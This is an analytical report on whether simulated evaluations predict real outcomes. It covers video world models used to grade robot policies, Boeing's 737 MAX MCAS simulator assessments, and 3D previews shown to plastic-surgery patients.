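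Guo and colleagues' model also understated success, but *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that two world models both made three tasks easier than they were in reality. That comparison used only 5 real and 11 simulated rollouts for each task and policy. Still, nobody can assume that a simulator understates success without checking it.

Choromanski and colleagues also tested changes the policies had not been trained for. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, and built matching scenes by hand. For the policy that had done best on the ordinary tasks, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the unfamiliar objects most. The correlation was 0.86, but with only four kinds of change to compare, its 95% interval includes zero. In the clips, many failures seemed to happen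 because the robot went for a more familiar object than the one it was told to move. For example, it went for a banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl.

The safety tests used the same image editing to create hazards. A language model kept only scenes where the danger depended on both the picture and the instruction, and where the instruction allowed a dangerous choice. In one simulation, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the robot's gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop on a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The team recreated both scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

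These tests show that a simulated accident can be a useful warning. A person can see that the gripper shouldn't be near the hand even if the simulator gets the force of the contact wrong, and a hardware test can then confirm the behaviour. But the team reports no comparable check of scenes in which the simulated robot behaved safely. Evaluators therefore can't tell from these results how many dangers the simulator missed, which they need to know before approving a robot.

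### Success that should have been failure

Video world models are especially likely to miss failures because they mostly learn from recordings of robots succeeding. *dWorldEval* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a rollout in which the commanded movements missed an object, but WorldGym, a world model by Quevedo and colleagues, showed the robot picking it up. Another model, from *WorldEval* (2025), added objects that didn't exist.

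A grader who scores the WorldGym clip as a success can't see that the gripper should have closed on empty air, because the clip doesn't show the commanded movements. Adding more graders wouldn't help, since they would all make the same error. Drawing the commanded positions over the footage, as Choromanski and colleagues do in an illustration, might help a grader notice when the object moves without the gripper reaching it.

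Li and colleagues gave four world models the recorded movements of successful and failed attempts and measured how much the generated changes between frames differed from the real ones. WorldGym's error rose from 0.347 on successful attempts to 0.650 on failed ones. For dWorldEval, their own model, it rose only from 0.315 to 0.352. All the models had the same training data, including about 1,000 failed attempts, so Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how the older models process actions. Those models started out as general video generators, and the robot's movements only weakly influence the video they generate.

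Ma and colleagues found something similar when they compared ways of feeding movements into one video generator. With a common method, the generated arm followed the real arm's path hardly better than when the generator received no movements (a score of 0.162 compared with 0.158). Drawing the movements as a map aligned with the picture raised the score to 0.353.

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines *optimism bias* as a model's tendency to predict success for actions that should fail. It lists six ways to turn a successful movement into a failing one, such as gripping too weakly or letting go too early. It finds the bias pervasive across 12 configurations of current models.

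Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, used the same kinds of changes but carried out the altered movements to confirm that they failed. On one set of 484 failures in a physics simulator, a released world model predicted success for 79%. It gave successful and failing movements almost the same average score, so its predictions were nearly useless for telling them apart. After further training that included verified failures, it predicted success for 30%. For 90% of failing attempts in tests with a cup and a physical robot arm, a model trained further on successes alone generated an ending closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. Including verified failures in the training data reduced this to 33%. Programs did all the scoring in these experiments.

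A less optimistic model doesn't always predict better. The repaired model also misclassified 38% of successes as failures, up from 31%. On another set of longer tasks, the released model predicted success for only 2.5% of the failures, but it also predicted failure for more than 99% of the successes. An evaluator therefore needs to test a simulator on both successful and failed rollouts.

*PlayWorld* (2026) instead trained a world model on a robot's autonomous play. Across 18 policies, with 20 real and 50 simulated rollouts each, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.88. The 95% interval is about 0.69 to 0.95, so the result is compatible with Runway's higher figure. The other world models tested did worse, and example rollouts show how false successes in the generated video could make their predictions too high.

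### Where a robot stops working

Optimism bias matters most near the point where a policy starts to fail. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for such points by moving, turning or resizing an object in small steps until a policy's success rate dropped sharply. They then ran the policy in seven world models under the same conditions. Most of their tests, including this one, used a physics simulator in place of the real world.

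In one case, a policy always picked up a bottle that was turned by 60 degrees but never picked it up at 80 degrees. Four of the seven world models predicted that the extra turn would improve the policy's success rate, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points instead of 100. Across 60 pairs of conditions, 95% of the models' predictions understated the size of the change. A ward manager who used such a model to decide how far medicine bottles could be turned would probably set the limit too high.

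The models also did badly at comparing policies. On 20 tasks, Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation between simulated and reference success rates across five policies, then averaged the results. The best world model reached 0.60, and the others ranged from −0.31 to 0.26. Running the physics program a second time gave 0.94, so chance differences between runs explain little of the gap.

This result and Runway's came from tests that measured different things, which may explain why they seem to conflict. Runway averaged each policy's score over many tasks before comparing policies, so mistakes on individual tasks could cancel out. Zhang and colleagues compared policies within each task. Three of their five policies were also versions of the same policy trained on different amounts of data, which may have made them harder to tell apart. Runway's model was not among the seven. The results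 suggest that developers can rely on a simulator more for choosing the best general-purpose policy than for choosing the best policy for one particular job.

Even the model with the best ranking was poor at predicting the stage of a task at which each policy failed, with a correlation of only 0.05. In a task about arranging blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of the reference runs and failed while placing it in 16%. In another world model, those figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on that model would try to improve the robot's placing, even though its main problem was grasping.

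### Drift

Li and colleagues measured how far the scene generated by dWorldEval drifts during a rollout. They commanded a simulated robot to make a series of movements and then reverse them, so the last frame should have matched the first. The error was 0.130 with 5 steps in each direction and 0.243 with 20. Without dWorldEval's memory of earlier frames, the 20-step error was 0.411.

Drift tends to make judges miss successes, because they can't mark a cup as placed if it has dissolved into the table. When Li and colleagues removed the memory, the correlation with real success rates fell from 0.91 to 0.79 in tests with several camera views. Optimism bias has the opposite effect, so a simulator with both problems can produce a roughly correct success rate even though many individual outcomes are wrong.

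Several general-purpose video generators that Ma and colleagues tested started plausibly but lost track of the camera angle and of which object was which over 40 seconds. The eight-second clips in the Veo study avoided much of this problem, but Choromanski and colleagues say that consistent rollouts of a minute or more are still a challenge. Runway's model can generate up to 30 seconds of video.

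Some scoring methods make drift more harmful. *RoboWorld* (2026) warns that visual errors can carry over into the results when an automated judge reduces a whole rollout to success or failure. Its own judge tracks the robot's progress instead. Human graders could also mark a clip as too distorted to score, but counting such clips as failures would make policies look worse for reasons unrelated to the robot.

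### Convincing footage

Realistic footage is not a reliable sign that a simulator predicts well. *World-in-World* (2025) tested video generators inside agents that had to plan and act, and found large gaps between scores for visual quality and success on the tasks. Yang and colleagues found that visual quality was a poor guide to whether a model followed the robot's commands, and that larger models were not reliably better at following them.

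Ma and colleagues' results look more favourable to visual quality. They collected world models from more than 100 teams in a public competition and had people score how well the generated rollouts matched real ones. Measures of visual fidelity had an average correlation of 0.78 with those scores. But the people used a scale that rewarded good footage directly:

| Score | Predicted outcome | Footage |
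|---|---|---|
| 3 | Correct | Good |
| 2 | Correct | Flawed |
| 1 | Wrong | Good |
| 0 | Wrong | Flawed |

Some of the correlation is therefore built into the scale. Even so, other visual measures were misleading. Two that reward a stable picture had correlations of −0.45 and −0.42 with the human scores, because a video where nothing moves is perfectly stable.

Asking people to spot generated footage doesn't solve the problem either. In *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test*, Fan, Chi and colleagues (2026) asked 13 people to tell real robot videos from generated ones. Videos from Hailuo, a commercial generator, and from versions of WoW-cosmos2, a model trained for robotics, fooled them most often. The share of a model's videos that people mistook for real correlated strongly with its scores for video quality (0.87) and physical realism (0.75).

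Fan and colleagues then tested whether a real robot could do what the videos showed. A program trained on real footage worked out the movements in each generated video, and the robot carried them out. The nine tasks ranged from closing a drawer to putting chopsticks into a bamboo tube.

| Source of the video | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Real recordings | 90% |
| WoW-wan | 40.7% |
| WoW-cosmos2 | 18.5% |
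| Kling | 9.9% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 8.6% |
| Hailuo | 2.5% |
| CogVideoX, Cosmos-Predict1 and Wan2.1 | 0% |

Hailuo's videos were among the best at fooling people, but they almost never gave the robot a workable plan. Fan and colleagues attribute the failures to the videos because the program worked well on real recordings. Some of the failures may instead have come from the program, which was not trained on generated images. The test also differs from grading a policy because the generators received only a starting picture and an instruction, so they had to generate the movements as well as the results. A model could be bad at generating movements but good at predicting the results of a given movement.

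Recognising that a clip is generated is also a different skill from recognising that its prediction is wrong. A person may see that a clip is generated because the table flickers, and still learn correctly from it that the robot will drop the cup. She may also be completely convinced by a clip of a successful grasp that would have missed in reality. To answer the realism questions in RENEW, for example, she has to notice that the predicted grasp is wrong. Fan and colleagues tested only whether people could recognise generated footage, and their sample of 13 participants was small even for that.

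### Pairing simulated and real rollouts

The most direct way to find wrong predictions is to compare each simulated rollout with a real one from the same starting point. Ma and colleagues built the WMBench benchmark to do this. It contains 2,989 recorded real trajectories on eight tasks, about half from people controlling the robot remotely and half from policies that sometimes failed. They took 324,000 generated segments from the competition entries and joined them into complete episodes. At 20 to 30 segments per episode, that is roughly 11,000 to 16,000 episodes. Three people scored each episode on the four-level scale.

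Unlike Runway's correlation, these scores show whether the simulator got individual outcomes right. The benchmark may make the task look easier than it is, because Ma and colleagues left out real rollouts whose outcomes people found ambiguous. A mismatch also doesn't always mean the simulator was wrong, since a real robot can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Repeating the reference runs, as Zhang and colleagues did, shows how much disagreement to expect from chance.

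Ma and colleagues also trained an automated judge to replace the human scorers. On more than 5,000 videos, it gave the same score as people 87.8% of the time and came within one level 99.2% of the time. But a one-level error can mean confusing a correct outcome (a score of 2) with a wrong one (a score of 1).

Paired rollouts can also correct a biased success rate. Engineers can estimate the rate from many simulated rollouts, then add the average difference in outcomes (real minus simulated) from a smaller set of pairs. This works whether the simulator understates or overstates success, as long as the paired scenes are typical of those the robot will encounter.

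How much physical testing this saves depends on how often a real rollout and its simulated counterpart have the same outcome. Suppose a policy succeeds half the time both in reality and in the simulator, and the outcomes match in a fraction a of n pairs. The variance of the corrected estimate is then about (1 − a)/n, compared with 0.25/n for the n real trials alone. If 90% of pairs match, the engineers need only 40% as many real trials for the same precision. If fewer than 75% match, this simple correction makes the estimate worse than ignoring the simulator, even though the simulator's overall success rate is right.

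Rare accidents are much harder to correct for. If a robot injures someone once in 1,000 deliveries on average, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 real deliveries will include no injuries. If the simulated deliveries include none either, the corrected estimate of the injury rate is zero.

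## Pilots' simulator tests and the Boeing 737 MAX

Some airliner failures are too rare for manufacturers to judge their danger from accident counts, so pilots fly the failures in a simulator and assess how serious they are. Boeing's pilots did this for the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), new flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. Partly because of their assessments, Boeing concluded that airline crews could handle an unwanted MCAS activation. MCAS later pushed the nose down repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in October 2018, and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

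### What MCAS did

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up when the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, was high. If that angle grows too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

After the crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reviewed Boeing's safety analysis in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). According to the report, MCAS moved the stabiliser only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed a high angle of attack. Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches that *trim* the aircraft, which means adjusting the stabiliser until the plane holds its course without a push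 or pull on the control column. If the sensor reading stayed high after they trimmed, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one during each flight, so a single faulty sensor could activate it. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, also describes a late design change. MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

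This change made a pilot's reaction time much more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and nine other aviation authorities. MCAS would have reached the old limit of 0.6 degrees in about two seconds, so a pilot who reacted after four seconds would have faced the same stabiliser movement as one who reacted after ten. Under the new limit, the movement would be 1.1 degrees after four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees after ten.

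### How a severity grade shapes a design

In a *functional hazard assessment*, a manufacturer lists the ways each function of an aircraft could fail and grades the effects as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A major failure may reduce the pilots' control or increase their workload, while a catastrophic one is likely to destroy the aircraft or kill several people. The grade determines how rare the failure must be and how thoroughly the manufacturer must analyse it. Under FAA guidance quoted by the House committee, no single component failure should be able to cause a catastrophe.

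Boeing graded unwanted MCAS operation in normal flight as "major". The House Committee notes that this grade was too low to require a safeguard such as a second sensor. According to the Indonesian accident report on Lion Air 610, quoted by AirInsight, the grade also meant Boeing did not have to do a more rigorous analysis. A judgment about how well crews would cope therefore helped decide how many sensors MCAS used.

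For more extreme manoeuvres, Boeing graded the failure as "hazardous", which meant its probability could be no higher than one in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by a one in 1,000 probability that the aircraft would be flying in those conditions, so the system could have a one in 10,000 probability of failing and still meet the target. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one in 1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests and did not belong in this calculation. The panel also had the impression that Boeing used its hazard assessments to document a design it had already chosen, when they should have driven the design.

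### The simulated failure

In an engineering flight simulator, Boeing made the stabiliser move at a rate and for a duration consistent with MCAS. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column grow heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to test how pilots responded to the movement regardless of its cause, so the simulation did not include one.

Boeing assumed that airline pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, counter it with the normal controls without exceptional skill or strength, and immediately trim away the extra force on the column. It also expected that, if the movement continued, they would recognise a *runaway stabiliser*, a failure that pilots already trained for, and follow the procedure from memory. They would hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot, set two cutout switches to stop the electric trim and then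 trim by hand with the wheel. These assumptions, which Boeing made for all its models, were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds, taking one to recognise the problem and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced these figures to guidance for test pilots, who know which malfunction is coming and what to do about it. The guidance required them to wait three seconds after recognising a malfunction before starting to recover from it. Manufacturers seem to have treated this deliberate delay as a prediction of how quickly airline pilots would react. The three-second figure is decades old, and the panel found no studies that supported it. A NASA study had found that active airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

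Boeing had contrary evidence of its own. In November 2012, an engineer emailed colleagues about recent simulator tests of a runaway stabiliser in a tightening turn. One pilot, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten and found the failure "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether to raise the grade to catastrophic "with the assumption that not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Between 2015 and 2018, six internal Boeing documents recorded a typical reaction time of about four seconds and graded the failure as hazardous, provided that pilots had training and worked as a team. They recorded that a reaction slower than ten seconds was catastrophic. The House Committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA.

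Two pilots are too few to show how common slow reactions are. If one of the two is too slow, the 95% interval for the share of slow pilots runs from about 1% to 99%. Suppose an unwanted activation happens once in 100,000 flights and a slow reaction always leads to a crash. The failure then causes one crash in 10 million flights if 1% of crews are too slow, and one in 200,000 if half are. The worldwide average at the time was one fatal airliner crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights, so the risk from this failure alone could be less than a third of the average or more than ten times it.

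### The missing alarms

Other systems besides MCAS use data from the angle-of-attack sensors. On the accident flights, a false reading also set off the *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's as a result of the same fault, which triggered separate alerts. Boeing simulated none of these effects, so its pilots had only one problem to identify. The airline crews had to work out which of several alarms mattered most and which checklist to follow first.

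The review process made the omission easy. For a new version of an existing aircraft, regulators look at what has changed and what the change affects. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and were not affected by MCAS, although MCAS depended on their readings. Boeing's analysis of sensor failures considered only the worst combination, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. That combination was already catastrophic without MCAS, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added the system. But MCAS had made a false reading from one sensor, which required only a single fault, much more dangerous.

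Boeing's engineers did discuss false readings. Notes from a June 2016 meeting show that they expected the stick shaker or other systems to react as well, and considered the effect of MCAS small in comparison. They saw no need for a redesign. The stick shaker was one of the alarms that later accompanied the failure, but the engineers had treated it as a reason to worry less about MCAS.

They also considered repeated activations. Earlier that month, a test pilot in a real MAX had found that MCAS kept undoing his attempts to trim. Boeing decided that several activations were no worse than one because it assumed that the crew would trim the aircraft fully after each. But if the crew falls slightly short each time, the errors add up. For example, if MCAS moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees each time and the crew reverses only 2 degrees, the stabiliser is 2 degrees out of position after four activations.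 When Indonesian investigators tried the failure in a simulator, the column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter.

### The accident flights

The NTSB based its account of the flights on preliminary accident reports. The table compares the event Boeing simulated with what happened on each flight.

| | Boeing's simulated event | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
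|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Not simulated | Left sensor reads about 20° higher than the right | Left sensor reads about 59° higher than the right |
| Other warnings | None | Stick shaker, airspeed and altitude disagreements | The same, plus a Master Caution alert |
| First nose-down movement | Rate and duration consistent with MCAS | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| First response | Assumed: crew trims at once | Crew trims nose-up | Captain reverses part of the movement, starting about 3 seconds after it ends |
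| Further movements | Judged no worse than a single one | More than 20 in six minutes | Another 5 seconds after the captain stops trimming |
| Cutout switches | Assumed: crew uses them if the movement continues | Crew continues with electric trim | Crew uses them while the aircraft is still out of trim |
| Final phase | Assumed: level flight | Crew no longer fully reverses the movements | Electric trim is on again, and MCAS pushes the nose down once more |

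The Ethiopian crew came close to doing what Boeing had assumed. They discussed the cutout switches soon after the second movement and then used them. But the captain had not fully reversed the first movement, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level, and the switches had turned off the electric trim that could have reduced the force needed. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, so the switches were no longer at cutout. MCAS activated again five seconds later.

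The Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. After several nose-down movements, that captain set the switches to cutout. He turned the electric trim back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew worked through three checklists and landed safely. So Boeing was right that a crew could survive the failure, but this crew did not recognise it immediately either. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from Boeing's assumptions.

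Telling pilots about the failure did not prevent the second crash. In November 2018, four months before that crash, the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the effects of a false sensor reading. Under the addition, crews were to follow the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the switches at cutout.

### Testing after the redesign

The NTSB states in a footnote that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a motion simulator after Boeing gave MCAS more authority in March 2016, and that the grades stayed the same. Boeing also planned for its own pilots and the FAA's to try the new version that summer, first in a simulator and then in flight. But those flights were meant to check how the aircraft handled with MCAS working, especially near a stall.

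The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the written safety assessment covered a version of the software with only the high-speed settings. Boeing did not revise the assessment when it added the low-speed settings because it considered high speed the critical case. The panel saw no documented safety analysis of any later version, including the one the FAA certified. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), the Indonesian investigators found that the new limit allowed much more movement than the original safety document specified.

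It is less clear whether the pilots who repeated the assessment experienced the full 2.5 degrees. The NTSB writes that Boeing's simulator tests included unwanted operation up to the maximum MCAS authority, but gives no figure in degrees. AirlineRatings, in an article on the Indonesian report, writes that Boeing tested neither the full 2.5 degrees nor repeated activations in a simulator. Both accounts could be true if the pilots tested the maximum only under the old limit. In that case, the second assessment did not cover the most important part of the change.

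### A sound verdict on a different event

"Major" may have been a reasonable grade for a stabiliser that moves once, with no other alarms, when the pilot is ready for it. If so, the pilots judged reasonably, and the mistake was to apply their grade to an event they had not seen. Leaving out a condition is a form of simulator error, even if the simulator calculates the aircraft's motion perfectly. As with graders of generated video, adding more test pilots would not have exposed the error.

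In these tests the pilot is part of the simulation as well as its evaluator, because the outcome of a stabiliser failure depends on how he responds. A ward manager who watches a video of a robot, by contrast, has no effect on what the robot does. The test pilot stands in for every airline crew that might face the failure, so if he reacts faster than they would, the simulator predicts the wrong outcome, even if he rates his experience honestly.

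The ten-second reaction in 2012 doesn't fit this explanation. In that test the simulator produced a catastrophe without any extra alarms, and the pilot recognised it as one. Boeing made its error later, when it relied on training and teamwork to keep other pilots from reacting so slowly. Boeing had also removed MCAS from the pilots' manuals, so airline crews lacked the training that the system's "hazardous" grade depended on.

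### Other causes

The simulator tests were one of many causes. The House Committee found that Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX, and that its staff worried that emphasising MCAS could increase training requirements. A few hours after its managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the manuals. The FAA official who agreed did not know that MCAS had been redesigned.

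By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing, and it received information about MCAS in fragments. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*.

The Indonesian report also blamed Lion Air's maintenance, its pilots and the Florida company that supplied the faulty sensor. The company could have found the fault before returning the sensor to service, and Lion Air's mechanics could have found it when installing the sensor. An alert that the plane's two sensors disagreed might also have revealed the fault, but a software error had disabled that alert on more than 80% of MAX aircraft.

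Several of these failures would have mattered less if the severity grade had been catastrophic. Reliance on one sensor would then have been hard to justify, and with two sensors MCAS could have compared their readings. The crews might then never have faced the failure that Boeing's pilots were supposed to assess.

### Recommendations and retesting

US rules already required manufacturers to consider the warnings a crew would receive and the action it would have to take. But FAA guidance allowed them to assume a correct response without spelling out how to account for several alarms at once. In September 2019, the NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations:

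- Boeing should reconsider every MAX safety assessment that assumed an immediate and correct response, taking account of all the alerts that could accompany the failure. Where necessary, it should change the design, procedures or training.
- Manufacturers of other large airliners should do the same.
- The FAA should notify foreign regulators of the problem.
- It should develop ways to test assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
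- It should then build these methods into its rules and guidance.
- It should develop standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent.
- It should then require such systems on large airliners.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review added that manufacturers should justify the reaction time they assume for each failure, and that test pilots should wait that long before responding. Its members also wanted the FAA to re-examine every "major" hazard that relies mainly on the crew's response, to check whether it could be catastrophic.

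Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), an expert board accepted Boeing's single integrated safety assessment of the redesigned system, dated August 2020. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, however, concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator retests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. Adding the missing alarms does little to improve such a test if the pilots have been prepared for them.

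A simulator can also get the feel of the controls wrong. When members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review tried Boeing's engineering simulator, they noticed it did not reproduce the resistance of the manual trim wheel. On the real aircraft, the wheel gets harder to turn as speed increases and the stabiliser moves further out of position. A crew that switches off the electric trim too early, as the Ethiopian crew did, has only this wheel to restore the trim. A pilot who practised the procedure in Boeing's simulator might reasonably rate it as easy, even if every alarm was sounding. The same simulator might still be good enough to test how pilots use the electric trim switches, so the panel recommended that the FAA check whether a simulator is realistic enough for each test.

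## Surgery patients shown a simulated result

A patient who looks at a computer-generated picture of her new nose is judging an outcome for herself, whereas Boeing's test pilots judged a failure that other crews would have to survive. A year later, she can compare the picture with her actual nose. She is also making a real decision, which removes one common reason why people's stated choices differ from their real ones.

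### How surgeons make and use previews

The simplest preview is a photograph that the surgeon alters in an editor such as Photoshop. Other systems first build a 3D model. Vectra photographs the patient with six cameras at once, and Crisalix, an online service, uses ordinary photographs taken from the front and both sides. For nose surgery, the surgeon reshapes the model to reflect what the patient wants and what surgery can probably achieve. For breast implants, the surgeon enters their size, shape and position, and the software predicts the new surface.

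Patients find three-dimensional previews more appealing than two-dimensional ones. Lekakis, Hens and colleagues showed both to 172 people who wanted nose surgery. 61% were satisfied with the two-dimensional preview, and 95% thought the three-dimensional one added something. The patients gave these opinions before surgery, so they could not know which preview was more accurate.

Patients use previews for several decisions. *Patient Perspective on Preoperative Simulation in Plastic Surgery* (El Sewify, Gorgy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies. Of 188 breast patients who answered a question about choosing an implant, 96% said the preview had helped. Of 75 facial surgery patients, 39 heard suggestions during the preview that they hadn't considered, and 31 of the 39 adopted them. In *A Pilot Study Evaluation of 3-Dimensional Imaging in Cosmetic Breast Augmentation* (Hutchinson, Castaldo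 and colleagues, 2021), 27% of the patients who had previews said the previews had affected their decision to have surgery. Other patients at the same clinic saw that implants alone wouldn't give them the shape they wanted, and many cancelled or added a breast lift.

An error that affects every preview equally matters when a patient is deciding whether to have surgery at all, but not when she is choosing between two implants.

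### How far results differ from previews

Yamamichi, Nakanishi and Chen (2025), in *Three-Dimensional Simulation Accuracy and Patient Satisfaction With Rhinoplasty*, used computer models to compare five features of 38 patients' noses in the previews with the results at least six months after surgery. On average, the tip of the nose projected 0.7 mm less than the preview showed, and the angle between nose and forehead was off by 1.7 degrees. The other three features did not differ significantly.

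Yamamichi and colleagues consider these errors small enough to be clinically acceptable, but the average preview moved the tip forward by 1.5 mm and the average operation moved it by 0.8 mm, so patients got about half the predicted change. The surgeons may have deliberately exaggerated the tip's projection in the previews to make the planned change easier to see. Patients and two surgeons also compared each preview with a photograph of the result. The patients' similarity scores averaged 72 and the surgeons' averaged 70, just below the 75 assigned to the second-highest of four possible answers.

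*Three-Dimensional Imaging for Breast Augmentation* (Roostaeian and Adams, 2014) studied 20 breast implant patients three months after surgery. A blinded researcher laid each preview over a scan of the result and measured the gaps. The previewed volume was off by about 27 ml on average, or 9% of the average implant, and by almost 100 ml in the worst case. The typical distance between the two surfaces was 4 mm. Roostaeian and Adams convert this distance into an accuracy of 98.4% by dividing a length by an area, so the percentage is meaningless.

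In 9 of the 40 breasts, the volume error was greater than 35 ml, the difference between a 285 ml and a 320 ml implant. A patient could still have chosen correctly between those two if the error came from her own tissue and affected both previews. But in the worst case, the patient chose an implant 50 ml larger than the surgeons' planning method recommended, and the software's default setting can't show the extra fullness this produces. A preview of a smaller implant would have been more accurate, so comparing the two would have misled her.

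Vorstenbosch and Islur (2017), in *Correlation of Prediction and Actual Outcome of Three-Dimensional Simulation in Breast Augmentation*, asked 3 surgeons and 10 trainees to judge how closely the simulation resembled the actual result for 20 patients. The average score was 55 out of 100, where 75 meant a good simulation. Simulations scored 60 for symmetric breasts and 41 for sagging ones, although only three patients had sagging breasts. For those three, the judges also tended to find the simulation more attractive than the result, which is the kind of error most likely to make someone approve an operation she would otherwise decline.

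Patients rated the simulation much more favourably in *Assessment of Patient Satisfaction Using a New Augmented Reality Simulation Software* (La Padula, Pensato and colleagues, 2022). The software, Arbrea, runs on a tablet and uses artificial intelligence trained on real patients' results. A year after surgery, 40 patients rated the resemblance between the simulation and their result at 3.4 on average, where 3 meant "very similar" and 4 meant "identical". The study excluded patients with sagging or asymmetric breasts, who are probably harder to simulate, and one of its authors has an email address at the company that makes the software. Despite the high ratings, La Padula and colleagues advise surgeons not to promise that the shape will match.

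*Artificial Intelligence and Esthetics* (2026), a review, describes a newer AI model trained on 3,030 pairs of before-and-after photographs of nose surgery. When 101 people tried to tell its pictures from photographs of real results, they were right 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Facial Aesthetic Surgery* (2026) describes another model that generates an "ideal" nose, which researchers compared with surgeons' designs. Neither test compared a patient's preview with her own result.

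### Whether a closer match means a happier patient

In Yamamichi and colleagues' study, patients who thought their new noses looked more like the preview tended to be more satisfied with them, with a correlation of 0.66. The correlation was 0.62 when surgeons judged the resemblance, so the link doesn't come only from happy patients giving high scores to everything.

But a nose that turned out well may please the patient and resemble an attractive preview at the same time. The surgeons also rated how good each result looked without seeing the preview, and this rating predicted satisfaction slightly better (0.71). It had a correlation of 0.75 with the resemblance that patients saw. From these figures, we can estimate the correlation between resemblance and satisfaction among patients whose noses looked equally good to the surgeons:

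(0.66 − 0.75 × 0.71) / √[(1 − 0.75²) × (1 − 0.71²)] = 0.27

With 38 patients, the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.55, so resemblance may have had little or no separate effect. The adjustment could also remove some of the effect of resemblance. The surgeon and patient designed the preview to look good, so a nose may look good partly because it matches the preview.

Van Waeyenberge, De Preter and Geeroms (2026), in *3D simulation in primary breast augmentation*, surveyed 126 patients three months after surgery. Of these, 122 were satisfied with the result, but only 109 agreed that the simulated preview had predicted it reliably, so at least 13 satisfied patients did not agree that the preview was reliable.

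### Whether seeing a preview changes satisfaction

In El Sewify and colleagues' pooled figures, patients who had seen a preview scored 75 out of 100 for satisfaction with their breasts after breast surgery, and those who hadn't scored 58. This difference may not be due to the previews, because the groups were not comparable. Patients without previews were 19 years older on average, and 41.5% of them had complications, compared with 4.1% of those with previews.

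Randomised trials avoid this problem, and they give little sign that previews make patients happier with their results. *A Prospective Evaluation of Three-Dimensional Image Simulation* (2018) found no significant effect on satisfaction after breast augmentation. The study enrolled 100 patients, but only 23 were in the randomised part because so many insisted on having a preview. With 10 patients in one group and 13 in the other, it could reliably detect only very large effects, of around 20 points on a 100-point scale if scores varied as much as in El Sewify and colleagues' review. According to the American Society of Plastic Surgeons' *Patients Opt for 3D Simulation for Breast Augmentation*, the researchers think satisfaction was already too high for previews to add much.

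Cruz (2015), in *Breast Augmentation*, randomly assigned 76 patients to see either a preview of their own result or photographs of average results. Three months after surgery, 25% of the preview group were dissatisfied with the accuracy of what they had been shown, compared with 5% of the photograph group. The previews showed perfectly round breasts, while real ones sagged more and were less full. Cruz had warned the patients that results might vary. She asked about the information, however, so patients who were dissatisfied with its accuracy may still have liked their surgical results.

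*Three-dimensional simulation of aesthetic outcome from breast-conserving surgery compared with viewing photographs* (Godden, Micha and colleagues, 2021) tested a more modest preview in a trial of 117 women with breast cancer who were about to have a tumour removed. The preview applied the average change in 135 earlier patients, leaving out the best and worst results, to a scan of each woman's own body. Women who saw it were more confident that they knew how they would look, with a median score of 8.9 out of 10, compared with 8.0 for women who saw photographs of other patients and 5.2 for those who heard only a description.

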